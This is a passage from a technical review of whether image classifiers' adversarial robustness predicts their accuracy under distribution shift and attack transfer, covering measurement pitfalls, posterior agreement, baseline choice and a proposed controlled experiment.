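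Human labels could separate the two, but *Defense That Attacks* reports none for its attacked images. People who don't know the study's purpose could label a random sample of these images, mixed with unaltered images and images attacked using standard source models. For each image, they would choose among the original label, the target model's answer, "something else" and "can't tell". Researchers have already had people relabel attacked CIFAR-10 images in a similar way. Another robust classifier could not replace the human labelers, because it might share the weakness.

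The researchers could then recalculate the four averages using only images that kept their original labels. If robust targets still had about 13% accuracy against robust sources, the models would share a real weakness. If their accuracy rose to nearly 48%, the figure for standard sources, most of the apparent transfer would have been targets correctly giving changed images a new label. Repeating the test at 4/255 would show whether the result also holds for attacks of the size that RobustBench uses on ImageNet.

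## Conditions for predicting one kind of robustness from another

Human labels can show whether an attack really transferred, but correct labels alone are not enough to predict one kind of robustness from another. The other conditions depend on what is being predicted.

### Guarantees, correlations and causes

The statement "adversarial robustness predicts shifted accuracy" could be any of three claims:

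- A guarantee is about a single model. It might say that a network will label at least 70% of a new camera's pictures correctly. This takes a proof, such as the coupling bound, and evidence that the new pictures satisfy the proof's assumptions.
- A correlation is about a collection of models in which the more robust ones tend to have higher shifted accuracy. This takes measurements on many models like the ones to which someone will apply the prediction. A correlation is enough for a buyer choosing between finished models, even if robustness has no effect on shifted accuracy.
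- A causal claim is about a change: raising a model's adversarial robustness would raise its shifted accuracy. This takes experiments that change robustness and keep everything else the same. A developer who wants to make a model more robust for the sake of its shifted accuracy needs this kind of evidence.

The causal claim is the hardest to establish because developers can't adjust robustness directly. They adjust the training method, which may affect accuracy under distribution shift in other ways. For example, Heinrich and colleagues' bird-sound models improved on outdoor recordings after adversarial training but had almost no resistance to attack. This result supports the claim that adversarial training improves accuracy under shift, but not that robustness causes the improvement.

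Researchers who study ordinary generalisation face the same problem. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 networks with different combinations of seven settings, such as depth and learning rate. They examined 40 measures that might predict the gap between a network's training and test error. A setting can change the gap by changing a measure, or it can change the two separately.

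A measure that records only a network's depth, and guesses at random between networks of equal depth, shows how a correlation can mislead. Its rank correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.362 across all the networks, but only 0.11 when the comparison was limited to networks that differed in a single setting and then averaged over the settings. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), a contest to predict generalisation, used this controlled comparison as one of its metrics.

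Jiang and colleagues also tested whether a measure still carries information about the gap once the training settings are known. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) interprets a score of 0 on this test as no relationship and a score of 1 as a strong possibility of a causal one. However, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) found that every measure it tested, including those that did well on average, got the direction of the effect wrong every time for at least one change to the training settings.

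### Robust to what?

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that robustness always relates a target, which should stay stable, to a modifier, which changes. A complete claim also states a domain (how far the modifier may change) and a tolerance (how much the target may change in response). With T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance, the target is robust if:

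$$d\big(T,\ T\mid do(M=m)\big)\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } m\in D$$

Here do(M = m) means that something sets the modifier to m, and d measures the resulting change in the target. Several properties that share the name "robustness" then look quite different:

| Property | Target | Modifier | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Accuracy | Pixel values | Every change of up to 8/255 |
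| Robustness to fog | Accuracy | Weather in the picture | Clear air to dense fog |
| Resistance to transferred attacks | Accuracy | Source model used for the attack | A stated list of sources |

One robustness claim implies another if both have the same target, modifier and tolerance, and the second claim's domain lies inside the first's. Robustness at 8/255 therefore implies robustness at 4/255, but not robustness to dense fog. "This model is robust" does not, on its own, imply any other robustness claim, because it doesn't specify a target or domain to compare.

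The definition is also relative to the model's initial performance, so a poor model can count as robust if its accuracy hardly falls. Freiesleben and Grote therefore treat good ordinary generalisation as a precondition for any useful analysis of robustness.

Two measures of robustness can disagree even when they concern similar changes to the same input. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (Scher and Trügler, 2022) compares the distance to the nearest input that gets a different label with the probability that a natural disturbance, such as a measurement error, changes the label. Suppose the disturbance is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Input A has a decision boundary 1.5 away, only on one side, so its label changes 6.7% of the time. Input B has boundaries 1.6 away on both sides, so its label changes 11% of the time, even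 though its nearest boundary is further away.

In experiments on two small datasets, Scher and Trügler found that the two measures ranked inputs somewhat differently. They recommend modelling the disturbances expected in each application, drawing random samples of them, and counting how many change the label. This works only for data with few input variables, so it can't be used on images.

### Posterior agreement

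Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, propose a measure whose target is the model's predicted probabilities instead of its accuracy. Posterior agreement needs two versions of each of N test images, one ordinary and one shifted or attacked, but it doesn't need their labels. The calculation has four steps:

1. Turn the model's scores for the K classes into probabilities, by making the probability of class j proportional to exp(βF_j), where F_j is its score. At β = 0 all classes are equally likely, and a large β puts almost all the probability on the top class.
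2. For each class, multiply its probability for the ordinary image by its probability for the altered one, then add up the products. The sum is the chance that two labels, one drawn at random from each set of probabilities, agree.
3. Multiply this chance by K, take the logarithm and average over the images.
4. Choose the β that makes the average as high as possible.

In symbols, with p′ and p″ for the two sets of probabilities:

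$$\mathrm{PA}=\max_{\beta\ge 0}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(K\sum_{j=1}^{K}p'_i(j)\,p''_i(j)\Big)$$

Posterior agreement ranges from 0 to log K, where K is the number of classes, so its maximum for two classes is 0.69. Suppose an attack changes a two-class model's answer on 10% of the images. If the model is equally confident about every image, its posterior agreement is 0.37. If it is almost undecided about the altered images on which its answer changed, its posterior agreement is about 0.62. The attack success rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, the model's low confidence gives some warning that its answers are unreliable.

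Carvalho and colleagues tested posterior agreement on one undefended and five defended CIFAR-10 networks. Under PGD, it mostly agreed with the attack's failure rate, except that it consistently identified the undefended network as weak. That network stayed confident in its wrong answers, while the most robust one became less confident. Under a different attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, the network that had been most robust under PGD ranked weakest. A ranking by posterior agreement therefore also depends on the attack used.

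For distribution shift, they altered up to five properties of handwritten digits, including hue, position and texture. Accuracy kept falling as more properties changed, while posterior agreement levelled off after the first few. They also used posterior agreement to choose when to stop training networks that could exploit a link between hue and digit. Test accuracy ranged from 2.8 points lower to 16.6 points higher than when they chose by validation accuracy, and was higher in most cases.

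Posterior agreement is higher when a model's outputs are consistent, whether or not they are right. A model that gives every image the same label gets the maximum score, which Carvalho and colleagues consider correct because no shift can affect its output. For the same reason, a model can score well if its output stays the same when the true label changes. In a test on film reviews, adding adjectives that reinforced each review's sentiment made a classifier more accurate but lowered its posterior agreement.

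Posterior agreement also requires two versions of the same image, so it can't be applied to newly taken photographs such as those in ImageNetV2. Carvalho and colleagues acknowledge that the theory covers only a finite set of possible labellings and treats them all as equally likely beforehand. They used different networks for the attacks and the shifts, so their results don't show whether agreement under attack predicts agreement under a shift.

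### What a valid prediction requires

Whichever measure researchers use, a prediction can fail in several ways:

- The true labels have to stay the same, or people have to relabel the images. Otherwise some "errors" are correct answers, and a model can look robust because it ignores real changes.
- The shift has to be covered. For a guarantee, this means that nearly every shifted input lies in the perturbation set of an ordinary one. For a correlation, it means that researchers have measured the link on similar shifts. *CTBENCH* (2024) compared ordinary, adversarial and certified training on corrupted handwritten digits. Certified training, which optimises a provable bound on the loss, helped with every corruption except changed brightness, where adversarial training failed too.
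- The attacks have to be strong enough. Suppose a weak attack leaves model A with 60% accuracy and model B with 50%, while a strong one leaves them with 20% and 45%. A study that used only the weak attack would rank them the wrong way round. Carvalho and colleagues found AutoAttack much more effective than plain PGD on the same CIFAR-10 networks. A guarantee needs a certificate.
- The analysis has to control for ordinary accuracy, because a better model tends to score higher on everything. This is difficult where shifted accuracy doesn't follow ordinary accuracy, as with Miller and colleagues' tissue slides.
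- The models have to vary in training data and method. In a collection made with one recipe, the correlation may reflect only the setting that varied. *Generalized but not Robust?* (2022) found that adversarial robustness and shifted accuracy both rose with the size of the training set. But filtering the training data lowered robustness in every task, while in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, removing 90% of the data raised shifted accuracy.

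For attack transfer, the condition that corresponds to coverage is a measured similarity between the source and target models. Gradient alignment is the most direct measure, but researchers have also compared how networks represent images. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) makes this comparison for many convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment. For some types of attack, a decision tree predicted the success rate of transferred attacks with over 90% accuracy. But the results varied between subsets of the data, and Klause and Bunzel say more research is needed before anyone generalises from them.

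One difficulty is that similarity varied little between pairs of networks, ranging from 0.32 to 0.57 with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores are comparable with Cox and Bunzel's, few pairs would meet their suggested cut-offs of 0.55 for a similar source and 0.35 for a dissimilar one.

### A correlation that disappears

The six models in this table are invented. They show what can go wrong when a study doesn't control for ordinary accuracy:

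| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial robustness | Shifted accuracy | Shifted accuracy minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 27% | 54% | −1 |
| B | 70% | 33% | 56% | +1 |
| C | 80% | 37% | 66% | +1 |
| D | 80% | 43% | 64% | −1 |
| E | 90% | 47% | 75% | 0 |
| F | 90% | 53% | 75% | 0 |

Across the six models, the correlation between adversarial robustness and shifted accuracy is 0.93, but it falls to exactly zero once we adjust both measures for ordinary accuracy. The models form three pairs, and both models in a pair have the same ordinary accuracy. The expected shifted accuracy is ordinary accuracy minus 15 points. The more robust model is two points better on shifted data in the first pair, two points worse in the second and no different in the third. Larger training sets could produce this pattern by improving ordinary accuracy, adversarial robustness and shifted accuracy.

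Controlling for ordinary accuracy can hide part of the effect of adversarial training on robustness to distribution shift, because adversarial training itself often lowers ordinary accuracy. A developer therefore needs to know relative robustness as well as effective robustness.

### Choosing the baseline

Controlling for ordinary accuracy also requires deciding which data count as ordinary. Suppose model P, trained on one photo collection, gets 80% on new photos from that collection and 60% on photos from a second. Model Q, trained on the second collection, gets 60% on the first and 80% on new photos from the second. Both get 65% on sketches. If the first collection counts as ordinary, Q seems more robust, because its accuracy rises by 5 points on sketches while P's falls by 15. The result reverses if the second collection counts as ordinary.

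Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found this problem when they compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC models generally seemed more robust on ImageNetV2 when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly seemed more robust when the baseline was YFCC accuracy. A model looks more robust when its baseline accuracy is measured on data unlike its training data, because that accuracy understates how good the model is.

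Their solution is to use both accuracies, x and y, to predict shifted accuracy:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b$$

The logit is the log-odds, and w_x, w_y and b come from fitting the equation to many models. Most of the apparent gains then disappeared. These are average effective robustness figures over four shifted test sets:

| Models trained on captioned images | ImageNet baseline only | Both baselines |
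|---|---|---|
| YFCC | +2.6 points | +0.8 points |
| LAION | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| Existing LAION models, not used in the fit | +22.6 | +1.3 |

In the comparison between ImageNet and LAION, adding the second baseline raised the share of variation explained on ImageNet-R from 22% to 98%. This casts some doubt on the large gains that Taori and colleagues measured for models with extra training data. If the adversarially robust models in a study also had different training data, a mismatched baseline could create a false link between adversarial and effective robustness or hide a real one.

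The method requires knowing what data every model trained on, so it can't be used when developers keep that data private. It also assumes that the two ordinary test sets resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted data. Shi and colleagues are unsure how to apply it to training methods that substantially change the training distribution. Adversarial training may be one of these, since it replaces training images with perturbed ones.

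### An experiment that could settle the matter

Existing studies each meet some of these conditions. An experiment that met all of them could go as follows:

1. Choose several perturbation sets, and have independent people label a random sample of the attacked images. Exclude or relabel images whose true label has changed, and drop any set that changes many labels.
2. Train matched pairs of models with the same design, starting weights, data and number of training steps. One model in each pair gets adversarial training and the other doesn't. Repeat this with several designs, datasets, training radii and types of adversarial training.
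3. Add a third version of each model, trained on random noise of the same size. Kireev and colleagues found that noise can work at least as well as adversarial training against image corruptions, so without this version any benefit of noise would look like a benefit of robustness.
4. Measure ordinary accuracy, robustness to strong attacks and similarity to a set of source models.
5. Publish predictions for data and models that nobody on the project has tested. One set of predictions should use ordinary accuracy alone, and another should add adversarial robustness. For attack transfer, one should use the target's robustness, another its similarity to the source, and a third both.
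6. Test all the models on the held-out shifts, and test the attacks on the held-out targets.

If adding adversarial robustness as a predictor makes the predictions for held-out shifts more accurate, robustness has predictive value beyond ordinary accuracy. If the adversarially trained model in each pair tends to have higher accuracy under shift, adversarial training is a cause of the improvement. To attribute the gains to robustness itself, the researchers would have to find that they grow with the robustness achieved across different training methods, and that models trained on noise gain less. The researchers should report each shift separately, because gains on noise and losses on fog could cancel out in an average.

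The number of pairs also matters. Suppose the effect is one percentage point and the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across training runs. One pair would be too few to detect the effect reliably, but 25 pairs would reduce the standard error to 0.3 points, which is enough.

The held-out shifts may be the hardest part to arrange. Researchers have used ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R for years, so methods that happen to do well on them are more likely to have stayed in use. Someone would have to take new photographs of new places, from new viewpoints and in new weather, and keep them private until the predictions were published.
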